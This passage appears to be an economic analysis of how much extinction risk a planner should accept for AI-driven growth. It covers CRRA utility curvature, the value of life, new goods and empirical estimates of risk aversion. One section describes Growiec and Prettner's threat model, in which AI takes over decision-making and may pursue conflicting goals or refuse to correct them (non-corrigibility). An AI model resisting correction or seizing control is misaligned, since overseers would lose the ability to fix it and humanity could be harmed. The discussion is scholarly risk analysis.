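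With larger prizes, the expected gain in log utility becomes infinite again. If getting the first heads on the nth toss multiplies consumption by e^(2^n), log utility rises by 2^n with probability 1/2^n. A planner with log utility would accept a 99.9 percent chance of extinction to play this game. A similar game can be constructed for any utility function without a ceiling, since some prize is always large enough to offset its small probability. This fails at γ = 2, where utility starts at 6 and cannot exceed 7, so no game can justify an extinction risk above 14 percent.

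Jones's singularity result for γ of 1 or below holds even if the singularity is very unlikely. If a technology had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing infinite consumption and otherwise changed nothing for the survivors, expected utility would still be infinite, and the planner would still accept near-certain extinction. Anyone could then override the detailed work on growth rates and safety by imagining a remote possibility of infinite consumption. With utility capped at 7, the same chance adds at most a billionth to expected utility.

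These arguments are strong against infinite prizes but weaker against very large finite ones, at least for log utility. If consumption rose by a factor of 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, log utility would rise from 6 to about 190. That gain would justify a 97 percent risk if it were certain to follow survival, but a one-in-a-million chance of it would justify a risk of only 0.003 percent. Or suppose consumption rises at least tenfold with probability one-tenth, at least a thousandfold with probability one-thousandth, and so on without end. Average consumption is infinite, yet the expected gain in log utility is exactly 1 and the cutoff is 14 percent. So under log utility, a cutoff of 100 percent requires either some probability of infinite consumption or finite prizes that grow roughly as fast, relative to their chances, as those in the second coin game. If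 consumption has any upper limit, a planner with log utility can accept alarmingly high risks for large, likely gains without letting every remote possibility determine the decision.

The first objection to a utility ceiling of 7 is that nobody has measured it. Jones's method adds 1/(γ−1) to the value of life today, which extrapolates from choices people make near their present incomes to every income they could ever have. The ceiling also has odd consequences for a rich society. At γ = 2, people who consume 100 times as much as Americans do today have a utility of 6.99, so they would refuse a one-in-500 risk however much it would raise their consumption. That may be right if growth only brings more of what people already have, such as a hundredth house, but it is harder to accept if growth would also bring things that nobody has yet thought of.

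### New goods

The economist Philip Trammell builds his objection on this last possibility. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that each extra horse adds less utility and that utility approaches a ceiling. Yet a middle-class person in a rich country today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. If both people's consumption were measured on a single scale, the modern person's would have to be more than infinite.

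Some listeners object that an owner of countless horses would enjoy the status of a Genghis Khan. Trammell answers by supposing that everyone in that society has their number of horses multiplied by the same factor, so nobody gains status. Others suggest correcting the inflation figures by working out how much income in the old economy would be as good as a modern income. He replies that in cases like this no such amount exists, because even an infinite income spent only on horses would be worse than a modern one.

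In Trammell's model, utility is the sum of what people get from each kind of good, and each kind has its own ceiling, so the overall ceiling rises in proportion to the number of kinds. Standard growth models with new products, which go back to Paul Romer's 1990 work, treat goods as fairly good substitutes, so enough of the old ones can always make up for the absence of the new. Trammell assumes that for at least some goods, no amount of the old can do this. He accepts that introducing a bigger loaf of bread would not raise the ceiling, since people could already buy two small ones.

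Trammell doesn't apply the model to Jones's gamble, but it fits easily. With curvature of 2 and a value of life of 6, his utility function becomes

u = 7L − L²/c

where c is total consumption and L is the number of kinds of good, both set to 1 today. If L never changes, this is exactly Jones's function. When consumption doubles and the range of goods stays the same, utility goes from 6 to 6.5 and the static cutoff is 7.7 percent. When the range doubles as well, utility goes to 12 and the cutoff is 50 percent. Infinite consumption of today's goods justifies a risk of 14 percent, while infinite consumption of twice as many kinds of good justifies 57 percent.

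New goods would also appear without the technology, so the planner should count only the extra ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the range of goods grows by 0.5 percent a year in an ordinary economy. If the technology raises consumption growth from 2 to 10 percent but does not speed up the arrival of new goods, the cutoff in Jones's second model is 5.3 percent, close to his own 4.9 percent. If it also raises the range's growth to 1 percent a year, the cutoff rises to 37 percent. The planner's caution at γ = 2 therefore depends on the assumption that the technology mostly produces more of what people already have, which is odd given that Jones expects it to speed up innovation.

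Nobody knows how fast the range of genuinely different goods is growing. Trammell suggests inferring it from a puzzle in finance. People's reluctance to hold shares implies high curvature, but their willingness to save for a richer future implies low curvature. New goods would explain the difference, because extra money will be more useful later, when there are more things to spend it on. In his model, the curvature that matters for risk is

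γ = (interest rate − rate of impatience) / (growth of consumption − growth of the range of goods)

An economist who ignores new goods leaves out the last term and gets a lower estimate of curvature. Suppose the interest rate exceeds the rate of impatience by 3 percentage points and consumption grows at 2 percent. The economist would then infer a curvature of 1.5 from saving behaviour. If attitudes to risk imply a curvature of 3, and new goods explain the whole gap, the range of goods is growing at 1 percent a year. Trammell lists other explanations for the gap, including habit and the wish to keep up with other people, and he doesn't claim that new goods are the main one. To the extent that these other explanations are right, the range is growing more slowly.

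The abstract of Trammell's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), adds that standard models overstate how far growth will lead people to spend on things other than consumption. Safety is one of those things. In the function above, doubling the range of goods while total consumption stays the same raises utility from 6 to 10 but lowers the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 2.5, because each dollar becomes more useful. People with a wider range of goods would therefore give up less of their income for protection, even though they would lose more by dying. Trammell draws the ironic conclusion that people who care most about the distant future might want to slow the arrival of new products for a while.

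New goods can also make the growth rate used in these models a poor measure of how much better off people become. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing at 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows at 1 percent. Food becomes so plentiful that people spend a rising share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1 percent. Everyone is better off than if the string quartet had never existed, because they have just as much food, and music as well. But a planner who judged the two paths by their growth rates would choose the one without music. Growth of 10 percent could therefore be worth much more or much less than Jones's formula implies, depending on what the growth consists of.

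Trammell's argument shows that a ceiling estimated from today's goods needn't hold in the future. It doesn't show that the ceiling will rise far, and his horse example compares two societies many centuries of invention apart. His model also puts no limit on the number of different things people can enjoy in a year, though there may be one if their time and attention are limited.

### The same problem at very low consumption

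Economists had already run into problems with CRRA utility at very low consumption. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling but falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. When γ is below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling, and log utility (γ = 1) has neither. Because no value of γ bounds utility at both ends, raising γ to avoid problems with infinite wealth creates problems with extreme poverty.

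John Geweke described one form of this in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), where he called the existence of expected utility "fragile". Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If people know its mean and variance, very low consumption is so improbable that expected utility is finite for every γ. If they have to estimate the mean and variance from past data, they must allow for the true variance being larger than the data suggest. The bell curve then becomes a t-distribution, which gives more probability to extreme outcomes. With γ above 1, the harm from very low consumption now grows faster than its probability shrinks, and expected utility is minus infinity. Log utility, which behaves worst in Jones's singularity, is the safest function here because the harm grows slowly enough for expected utility to stay finite.

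The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman turned this into an argument about climate policy that became known as the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) assumed for illustration a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain. He argued that no amount of past experience can pin down the probability of disasters far outside that experience. Under his assumptions, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and a society should give up almost anything today to secure it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would miss this because it is based mainly on the middle of the distribution.

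To get a finite answer, Weitzman limited how bad the worst outcome could be. He based the limit on a number like the value of a statistical life, but for the end of civilisation or of the natural world. The answer then depends on that number, which he presumed was very large.

William Nordhaus, whose models were among those Weitzman criticised, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. He gave a simpler version in which the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k. A smaller k makes disasters more likely. Expected utility is finite as long as γ is below k + 2. For example, it is finite at γ = 2.5 with k = 1.5, and infinitely negative at γ = 3.5 with k = 1. The theorem therefore needs both a high enough chance of disaster and a steep enough utility function. Nordhaus looked at past collapses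 in consumption and found them too rare to meet the condition.

Nordhaus also criticized the utility function itself. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and he proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so. He added that the theorem doesn't include policies, and that if nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect what people do, however bad they are. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the technical form he had given them. This retreat was reasonable, because the asteroid example undermines infinite disutility but not Weitzman's point that unlikely disasters can dominate a sensible calculation.

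Jones's models avoid infinite losses much as Weitzman suggested. If humanity goes extinct, each person loses a finite amount of utility for every year of life lost, and the value of a statistical life determines that amount. This limits the loss from extinction, but the utility of people who survive in extreme poverty still has no lower bound. At γ = 2, living on a thousandth of today's consumption has a utility of −993, so the planner would much prefer extinction.

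## Where the model sets the worth of being alive

Two planners who agree about the curvature of utility can still disagree about extinction risk because they value being alive today differently. In CRRA models the constant ū sets this value, and modellers have chosen it in two ways. Jones picks the ū that makes a year of life in the United States worth six years of consumption, which ties it to the value of a statistical life. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner instead pick the consumption level at which being alive is worth nothing, which then determines the value of a year of life. The two methods give similar answers under log utility, but at γ = 2 they produce risk cutoffs that differ by a factor of nearly 7,000 for the same technology.

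### Growiec and Prettner's model

Growiec and Prettner study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth would explode only if this AI also took over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back production. That takeover would bring both the extra growth and the danger.

Their route to extinction has four steps. The AI arrives with probability p1 and takes over with probability p2. With probability p3, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p4 that the AI is not "corrigible", meaning that it won't correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. Then

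p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4

which is 19 percent if every step has a probability of one-half. The last term is their main addition to Jones's model, since it lets extinction come long after adoption. They don't try to estimate the four probabilities. They ask how much risk a planner would tolerate if a takeover raised growth from 1.75 percent a year to somewhere between 5 and 40 percent. Their central case is 30 percent, based on the past growth of computing power, with a discount rate of 3 percent.

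Their utility function is

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1

where c is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level below which a person dies. (They write θ for γ.) At subsistence c is 1, so utility is zero, the same as death. This is the CRRA family again, with ū equal to 1/(γ−1). It has two attractions. Nobody above subsistence counts as worse off than dead, and it makes no difference whether the modeller measures consumption in dollars or cents, provided that subsistence is in the same unit.

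| Curvature γ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(One sentence of the paper gives 0.0028 percent for γ = 1.5, but the table and the discussion both give 0.28 percent.) In the last column, the planner knows that the AI will eventually kill everyone, cares only about when, and accepts a distant extinction because it discounts the future.

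An earlier version of the paper treated γ = 2 as the realistic case and put the tolerable risk at one in 100,000. The April 2026 revision uses 1.5 instead, which raises the tolerable risk about 240-fold. Growiec and Prettner attribute this sensitivity to risk aversion, and conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would refuse the technology unless it were almost completely safe.

### Where the extra caution comes from

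Risk aversion explains only a small part of it. To see this, it helps to rearrange the cutoff for a one-off gamble so that the value of life stands on its own. With r again as the effective discount rate, define

A(g) = g / (r + (γ−1)g)

This is the average yearly benefit of growing at rate g instead of staying at today's level, with later years discounted. Its unit is one year of today's consumption. If growth is g0 without the technology and g1 with it, the cutoff is

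P* = [A(g1) − A(g0)] / [v0 + A(g1)]

The numerator is what the technology adds, and the denominator is everything that extinction would destroy. Curvature, growth and discounting all enter through A. The value of a year of life today, v0, appears once, in the denominator.

Growiec and Prettner never report v0. They don't give a number for starting consumption either, describing it only as today's level, but their tables reveal it. Under log utility, with 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting, A is 10 with the technology and 0.583 without. Their cutoff, to four digits, is 45.36 percent, so

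9.417 / (v0 + 10) = 0.4536

and v0 is 10.76. With their function v0 is the logarithm of starting consumption, so starting consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. Other combinations of growth and discounting in their table give the same number, and so do the results for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2. It is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

For other values of γ, their function implies

v0 = (c0^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1)

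where c0 is starting consumption. At γ = 2 that is simply c0 − 1. The next table shows what this means for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, and what happens to the cutoffs if v0 is 6 at every curvature, as in Jones's paper.

| Curvature γ | Implied v0 | Implied value of a year of life | Published cutoff | Cutoff with v0 = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | $430,000 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | $17 million | 0.28% | 16% |
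| 2 | 47,000 | $1.9 billion | 0.001% | 8% |

When γ goes from 1 to 2, the published cutoff falls by a factor of about 39,000, compared with 7.5 if v0 is fixed at 6. The value of life also rises from 11 to 47,000 years of consumption, an increase nobody chose, and this accounts for the remaining factor of about 5,200.

At γ = 2 their ceiling on utility is 1, and people today are already at 1 − 1/47,000. Even infinite consumption could raise utility by only about one part in 47,000, so almost no risk is worth taking for it. In Jones's version people today have six-sevenths of all possible utility, so more consumption could still raise it by up to a sixth.

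Nobody behaves as though a year of life were worth $1.9 billion. Someone with this function at γ = 2 would give up 4.5 percent of her consumption for the rest of her life to avoid a single one-in-a-million chance of dying. With v0 = 6 and the same γ, she would give up about 24 cents a year.

The results for delayed extinction change in the same direction. With v0 = 6, the earliest acceptable dates for certain extinction are 34, 63 and 85 years from takeover, instead of 42, 196 and 379. Growiec and Prettner also work out a case at γ = 1.5 with a 0.003 percent risk of immediate extinction, in which an AI that isn't corrigible kills everyone after 50 years. Their planner accepts at most a 1.2 percent chance that the AI isn't corrigible. With v0 = 6, the limit is 68 percent.

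At γ = 1.5, the planner would accept a yearly risk that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, provided it starts low enough. A completely safe version of the technology makes people better off, so a version with a small enough risk must do so too. Growiec and Prettner report that the planner would never accept such a risk, because their numerical method found no acceptable level. But with their own numbers, the planner accepts a risk that starts at about 0.004 percent a year. With v0 = 6, the starting risk can be about 0.3 percent.

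### How low is subsistence?

The figure of 47,000 looks like yearly consumption per person in a rich country, in dollars. If so, subsistence in the model is one dollar a year. Whatever the figure's origin, an American who consumes $40,000 a year would reach subsistence at 85 cents a year, too little to live on.

Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed nations, where people live not much better than most people in history have. People survive at that level, so American consumption is more than 50 times subsistence, but the ratio is probably much closer to 100 than to 47,000. If it is 100, subsistence is $400 a year, and Growiec and Prettner's method gives cutoffs of 64 percent at γ = 1, 6 percent at γ = 1.5 and 0.5 percent at γ = 2. The cutoff at γ = 2 is then about 470 times the published one, even though curvature, growth and discounting are unchanged.

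Half a percent is still very cautious, because a year of life at γ = 2 would be worth 99 years of consumption. A more believable subsistence level therefore removes most, but not all, of the gap between the two papers. The log-utility results hardly depend on the subsistence level, and Growiec and Prettner use log utility to calculate how much to spend on avoiding extinction.

### The same test applied to Jones

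Jones ties his function to evidence at the top, so the place to look for trouble is the bottom. Once v0 and γ are fixed, the zero-utility level of consumption follows:

zero-utility consumption = today's consumption × [1/(1 + (γ−1)v0)]^(1/(γ−1))

At γ = 2 and v0 = 6, this level is one-seventh of today's consumption. The table gives it in dollars, based on average consumption of $40,000. The last column shows roughly when the average American passed it, assuming consumption has always grown at 2 percent a year, the rate Jones gives for American incomes.

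| Curvature γ | Zero-utility consumption per year | When the average American passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | long before 1870 |
| 1.5 | $2,500 | 1880s |
| 2 | $5,700 | 1920s |
| 3 | $11,100 | around 1960 |

Taken literally, the function with γ = 3 implies that the average American of the 1950s would have been better off dead. Average consumption in the least developed nations is about $800, a fiftieth of the American level. Every row except the first implies that living on that amount is worse than death, and that the same was true for most people who have ever lived.

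The function undervalues life even where utility is still positive. A year of life includes that year's consumption, so it should be worth at least as much as the consumption, and v should never be below 1. Jones repeats this point from Rosen in a note to his graph of the value of life, but his formula gives a v below 1 for anyone consuming less than $11,400 a year at γ = 2, or less than $19,200 at γ = 3.

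None of this affects Jones's own cutoffs, because consumption in his models starts at the American average and only rises. Suppose utility is 6 + log c below today's average and 7 − 1/c above it. The two pieces meet at today's average with the same utility and the same value for an extra dollar. A planner with this utility function has γ = 2 for every gain that Jones considers, so her cutoffs are exactly his, but the consumption level at which utility is zero falls back to $99. The cutoffs are therefore reliable for a country of average Americans, but much less reliable for a decision about humanity, because most people consume less than that.

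Someone who wants to keep a single γ at all levels of consumption has little freedom in choosing γ and v0. If v0 is 6 and life on $800 a year is worth living, γ can't exceed about 1.2. At that value, the cutoff for 10 percent growth in Jones's second model is 19 percent, about four times his figure for γ = 2. If γ stays at 2, v0 has to rise to 49 before life on $800 is worth living. A year of an American's life would then be worth almost $2 million, and the value of a statistical life for a 40-year-old would be $78 million instead of $10 million.

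### How comparisons between countries handle it

Economists who compare welfare across countries face this problem directly, because their data include very poor people. Earlier work, which measured only income, had found that inequality between countries did not fall in the decades up to the 1990s. Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, counted length of life as well and found that inequality did fall, because people in poorer countries had gained so many years of life.

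According to a summary by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), they put a dollar value on the change in life expectancy at birth in 96 countries between 1960 and 2000, based on research into what people will pay to reduce risks. They objected that older indices, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, gave arbitrary weights to life expectancy and literacy.

A method like this needs utility to reach zero at an income below those of the countries it covers. With γ = 2 and v0 = 6, each year lived on $800 has a utility of −43. If life expectancy in a country with that income rose from 40 to 60, the calculation would count the 20 extra years as a loss. Longer lives in the poorest countries would then make the world look more unequal.

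Other comparisons of this kind have assigned negative utility to some people in the poorest countries, and the economists who made them accepted that their figures might understate welfare there. This is tolerable in a ranking of countries, because it distorts only a few entries near the bottom. It is more serious in a calculation about extinction, because any person's negative utility counts as a reason to let everybody die. Suppose one group lives on $800 a year and everyone else on $40,000. At γ = 2, humanity's total utility today is negative once the poor group exceeds about an eighth of the population.

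### A value of life between 3 and 12

Jones's figure of 6 for v0 is uncertain. If valuing a statistical life at $10 million gives a v0 of about 6, then $5 million gives about 3 and $20 million gives about 12. The table shows the cutoffs in his second model for 10 percent growth, with no change in death rates.

| v0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 17% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
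| 6 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 9 | 29% | 7.3% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 12 | 24% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

Quadrupling the value of life halves the cutoff under log utility and reduces it to between a quarter and a third of its original level at the higher curvatures. The value of life matters less under log utility because the gains from growth are large, and extinction would destroy them along with the life people have now.

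In this range, curvature matters more than v0. A planner with log utility would need a v0 of 77 to be as cautious as Jones's planner with γ = 2. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes Jones's model as implying that explosive growth outweighs the risk only if utility is nearly logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. That summary is fair to Jones because he holds v0 fixed, but it would be a poor fit for Growiec and Prettner, whose v0 rises by a factor of more than 4,000 between γ = 1 and γ = 2.

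The first of Jones's models, where the planner decides how long to run the technology, is more sensitive to v0. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, a log-utility planner with a v0 of 3 runs it for 70 years and accepts an even chance of extinction. At γ = 2, a planner with the same v0 runs it for ten years and accepts a total risk of 9.6 percent. If v0 is 10 or more, the planner doesn't start, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. A value of a statistical life of about $16 million would be enough to keep the planner from starting.

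### Rich and poor people's willingness to gamble

The rearranged cutoff formula quantifies Jones's point that poor people should be more willing than rich people to risk their lives. Everyone in the next table has the same utility function, which gives a v of 6 at $40,000. The technology raises growth in each person's consumption from 2 to 10 percent, and each person decides for herself.

| Yearly consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
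|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 45% | 34% | 47% |
| $40,000 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| $200,000 | 32% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| $1 million | 28% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The millionaire and the person on $5,000 differ little under log utility, but by a factor of about 250 at γ = 2. Rich people with ordinary curvature should be the most cautious, so if wealthy founders of AI companies are more willing to take the gamble than the public, something other than their wealth has to explain it. They may have unusually low curvature, expect a larger share of the gains, or think the danger is smaller.

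In the top row of the table, for someone on $5,000 a year, the most curved of the three functions gives the highest cutoff, whereas it gives the lowest for everyone else. Higher curvature makes extra money worth less to the rich, but it also makes the value of life fall faster as consumption drops below the American average. At γ = 2, a person on $5,000 is already below the zero-utility level and has little to lose. Someone on less than about $2,900 a year would accept any risk because, in the model, her whole future without the technology is worse than death. Below about $950, she would prefer death even to a perfectly safe version of the technology.

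These last results come from the zero point, not from evidence about the poor, though poor people may well be more willing to take risks for a better life. The results also hold for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. Suppose half the world consumes $40,000 and half $5,000, with γ = 2. If growth speeds up equally for both halves, the planner accepts up to a 24 percent risk of extinction, compared with 4.9 percent in a world of average Americans. If growth speeds up only for the rich half, the planner accepts at most 3.4 percent.

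Much of that 24 percent depends on the value the function assigns to life on $5,000. With the two-part function described above, which is logarithmic below today's American average, the same planner accepts a 13 percent risk if everyone shares in the growth and a 2.9 percent risk if only the rich half does. Jones's choice of an average American hides how much the result depends on how bad the function makes poverty and on who would receive the gains.

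## What evidence says about curvature

Economists have estimated γ for decades, mostly to study taxes, saving and share prices. Their estimates run from well below 1 to above 10, a range wide enough to produce almost every possible risk cutoff in Jones's second model.

### Working hours

If wages rise by 1 percent, each hour of work buys 1 percent more, which is a reason to work more. But people with no other income who keep the same hours also consume 1 percent more, which lowers the value of an extra dollar by γ percent and is a reason to work less. The reward for another hour therefore changes by 1 − γ percent. If γ is far above 1, these people should cut their hours sharply when wages go up.

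*A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) infers the curvature parameter γ from 33 sets of estimates of how wages and unearned income affect work. The estimates cover groups that include married women, retired people and low-income families. The implied values of γ average 0.71 and range from 0.15 to 1.78.

These figures could be too low if people need more consumption when they work. High earners might then keep working even though an extra dollar does little for them. Chetty put an upper limit on this effect by looking at people who lose their jobs, whose consumption falls by less than 10 percent. Even assuming a 15 percent fall, he found that the average γ rose only to 0.97. A γ above 2 would require wage increases to reduce work more than any of the 33 studies found.

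### Financial risk and saving

Studies of investment and insurance usually give higher values of γ. Shares tend to do badly when people are already short of money, so investors want a higher return for holding them. The more curved their utility, the higher that return has to be. Economists estimate γ from this extra return using the consumption Euler equation, which links changes in people's spending to the returns on their assets.

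Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates of this kind from 92 studies. The mean was 23 and the median just under 4. They found severe publication bias. An imprecise study can produce almost any number, and researchers and journals tend to discard results that are negative or statistically insignificant, which leaves too many large positive ones. Elminejad and colleagues calculate that this bias inflates the mean about sevenfold. After correction, the mean is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the method. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), also finds that publication bias inflates the estimates.

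They also counted the values of γ that modellers assume rather than estimate. The most common assumption was 10, while the most common estimate was 1. Many modellers simply cite a 1985 paper that called 10 a reasonable upper limit.

Economists also estimate γ from how saving responds to interest rates. Higher rates give people a reason to spend less now and more later, but people with a high γ prefer to keep their consumption steady. A meta-analysis by Havranek (2015), cited by Elminejad and colleagues, found that, after correction for bias, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate raises consumption growth by about a third of a point. In the CRRA family, γ is the inverse of that response, so it is about 3. Economists disagree about whether this number measures attitudes to risk or only attitudes to the timing of consumption.

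One explanation for the gap between financial and labour-market estimates is that people can't easily adjust some of their spending. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion* (Chetty 2004) studies goods such as housing, which are costly to change. Someone whose income falls by a tenth won't usually move to a slightly smaller house, so the whole cut falls on food, clothes and holidays. She so dislikes moderate losses far more than we would expect from the long-run usefulness of money. Chetty found that curvature for moderate changes was about ten times as high as for large ones. If he is right, the low labour-market figures are the better guide to a technology that would multiply everyone's consumption.

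### Life satisfaction and official values

Surveys of life satisfaction give values of γ a little above 1. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used six surveys covering more than 50 countries and found values between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. The method assumes that moving from 5 to 6 on the satisfaction scale is as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9. If people near the top of the scale run out of room to report further gains, the method will overstate γ.

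Governments need γ to compare gains to rich and poor people, or to present and future generations. The British Treasury's guide to policy appraisal, the Green Book, uses 1 for discounting the future and 1.3 for comparing income groups. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed about 200 experts on discounting, whose own values for γ had a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35. These figures are partly judgements about fairness, so they are weaker evidence of how people value money.

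The table applies the estimates to Jones's second model, with v0 = 6 throughout.

| Evidence | γ | Risk cutoff for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours, average | 0.71 to 0.97 | 41% or more |
| Working hours, upper bound | 2 | 4.9% |
| Asset returns, economics studies | 1 | 36% |
| Asset returns, finance studies | 2 to 7 | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| Saving | 3 | 1.9% |
| Life satisfaction | 1.26 | 17% |
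| Experts on discounting, mean | 1.35 | 14% |

If γ is 0.8 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because utility grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it.

### How the value of life changes with income

Unlike these methods, the value of a statistical life involves the choice that the models are about, between consumption and survival. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, rich people should pay far more than poor people to avoid the same risk of death. The income elasticity of the value of life, the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1 percent, is therefore a direct test of γ.

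A year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) dollars. When consumption rises by 1 percent, u(c) rises by 1/v percent, from the definition of v, and u′(c) falls by γ percent. The value of the year therefore rises by both amounts together:

income elasticity of the value of life = γ + 1/v

With v at 6, the elasticity should be 1.17 at γ = 1, 2.17 at γ = 2 and 3.17 at γ = 3. This assumes that consumption rises in proportion to income and that richer people don't have more years left to live. Since 1/v is positive, γ must be lower than the elasticity. Chetty credits Louis Kaplow (2005) with showing that the elasticity limits γ in this way.

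Most measured elasticities are around 1 or lower. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used 953 estimates from 68 studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. They compared estimates within each study to keep differences in method between studies from distorting the result. The elasticity for the United States was 0.72, or 0.52 after they corrected for publication bias. The corrected elasticity for 13 other countries was 1.10. Their more cautious method gives 95 percent confidence intervals of 0.06 to 0.97 for the United States and 0.96 to 1.25 for the other countries. The elasticity of 1.17 implied by log utility is within the interval for the other countries but above the American one, and the 2.17 implied by γ = 2 is far above both.

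Surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety give similar results. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) reports an income elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. American regulators typically assume 0.4 to 0.6, according to *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life* (Hammitt and Robinson, 2011). Taken literally, that assumption implies a γ below 0.6, well under the 1 or more that most economists use for discounting.

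An elasticity of 1 means that a year of life is worth the same number of years of consumption to everyone. If that number is 6, γ is 0.83 and utility has no ceiling. Jones's planner would then accept an 80 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth. With the American elasticity of 0.52, γ is 0.35, and the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. So the most direct evidence on the tradeoff between money and survival supports the planners in these models who accept the most extinction risk.

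But no single elasticity seems to hold from the poorest countries to the richest. Viscusi and Masterman calculated what different elasticities would imply for the value of a life in the average low-income country, where income per person was $621 in 2015. At 0.52, a life would be worth $931,000, or about 1,500 years of income. At 2, it would be worth about $1,200, or less than two years of income. Neither figure is believable. They also found that the elasticity fell from 2.6 among the lowest estimates of the value of life to about 0.3 among the highest. This suggests that the elasticity falls as people get richer, but they call this support indirect, and India and Pakistan were the only poorer countries in their data.

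### The evidence from health spending

Hall and Jones reached a different conclusion from changes over time. In their simplest model, the best ratio of health spending to other consumption is

health spending / other consumption = η × v

where η is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 percent. If η stays the same, health spending should rise relative to other consumption exactly as fast as v does.

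Between 1950 and 2000, total resources per person grew by 2.31 percent a year and the American health share about tripled, to 15.4 percent. If spending was optimal in both years, η didn't change, and v was 6 in 2000, the formula gives a 1950 health share for each value of γ.

| Curvature γ | Implied health share in 1950 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.1% |

The actual figure of 5.2 percent corresponds to a γ of about 1.8, at which Jones's planner accepts a risk of 6 percent for 10 percent growth. Hall and Jones's estimates of what it cost to save a life lead to a similar result. For people aged 40 to 44, the cost of saving one more life rose from $160,000 in 1950 to $1.89 million in 2000, in constant dollars, which is 4.9 percent a year, or 2.1 times as fast as income. If the country spent the right amount on health throughout, the value of life rose equally fast,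 so its income elasticity was about 2.1.

The usual alternative explanation is that medicine improved, so there was more worth buying. For log utility to fit the rise in spending, η must have been about 2.7 times as high in 2000 as in 1950. Hall and Jones accept that new technology played a part but argue that it can't explain the whole rise, for two reasons. First, nobody has to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, yet the health share has risen in nearly every advanced country, despite very different ways of paying for care. Second, inventors choose what to work on, and they develop expensive treatments because people are willing to pay for them.

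Their argument still depends on the United States having spent the right amount on health, which their own figures give reason to doubt. In 2000, another year of life for someone in her early forties cost about $52,000, while Jones later calibrated the value of a year at $250,000. On those numbers, Americans were spending far too little on health. A constant shortfall wouldn't affect the trend, but a shrinking one would make the cost of saving a life rise faster than the value of that life.

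Suppose that a life was worth $9 million in 2000, the top of the range that Hall and Jones report, and that its value had risen only in proportion to income. A life in 1950 would then have been worth $2.8 million, about 18 times the cost of saving one. By 2000 the ratio would have fallen to about 5. If Americans in 1950 missed chances to save lives for so much less than those lives were worth, perhaps because fewer people had health insurance, the health data are compatible with an elasticity of 1.

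### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Comparisons between people alive at the same time give elasticities of about 0.5 to 1.1, which imply a γ below 1. Comparisons over time give higher figures, and no single γ fits both sets of results. Besides the health data, Viscusi and Masterman cite Costa and Kahn (2004), who found elasticities of 1.5 to 1.7 as American workers' incomes rose. With v at 6, those imply a γ of 1.3 to 1.5 and a cutoff of 10 to 14 percent.

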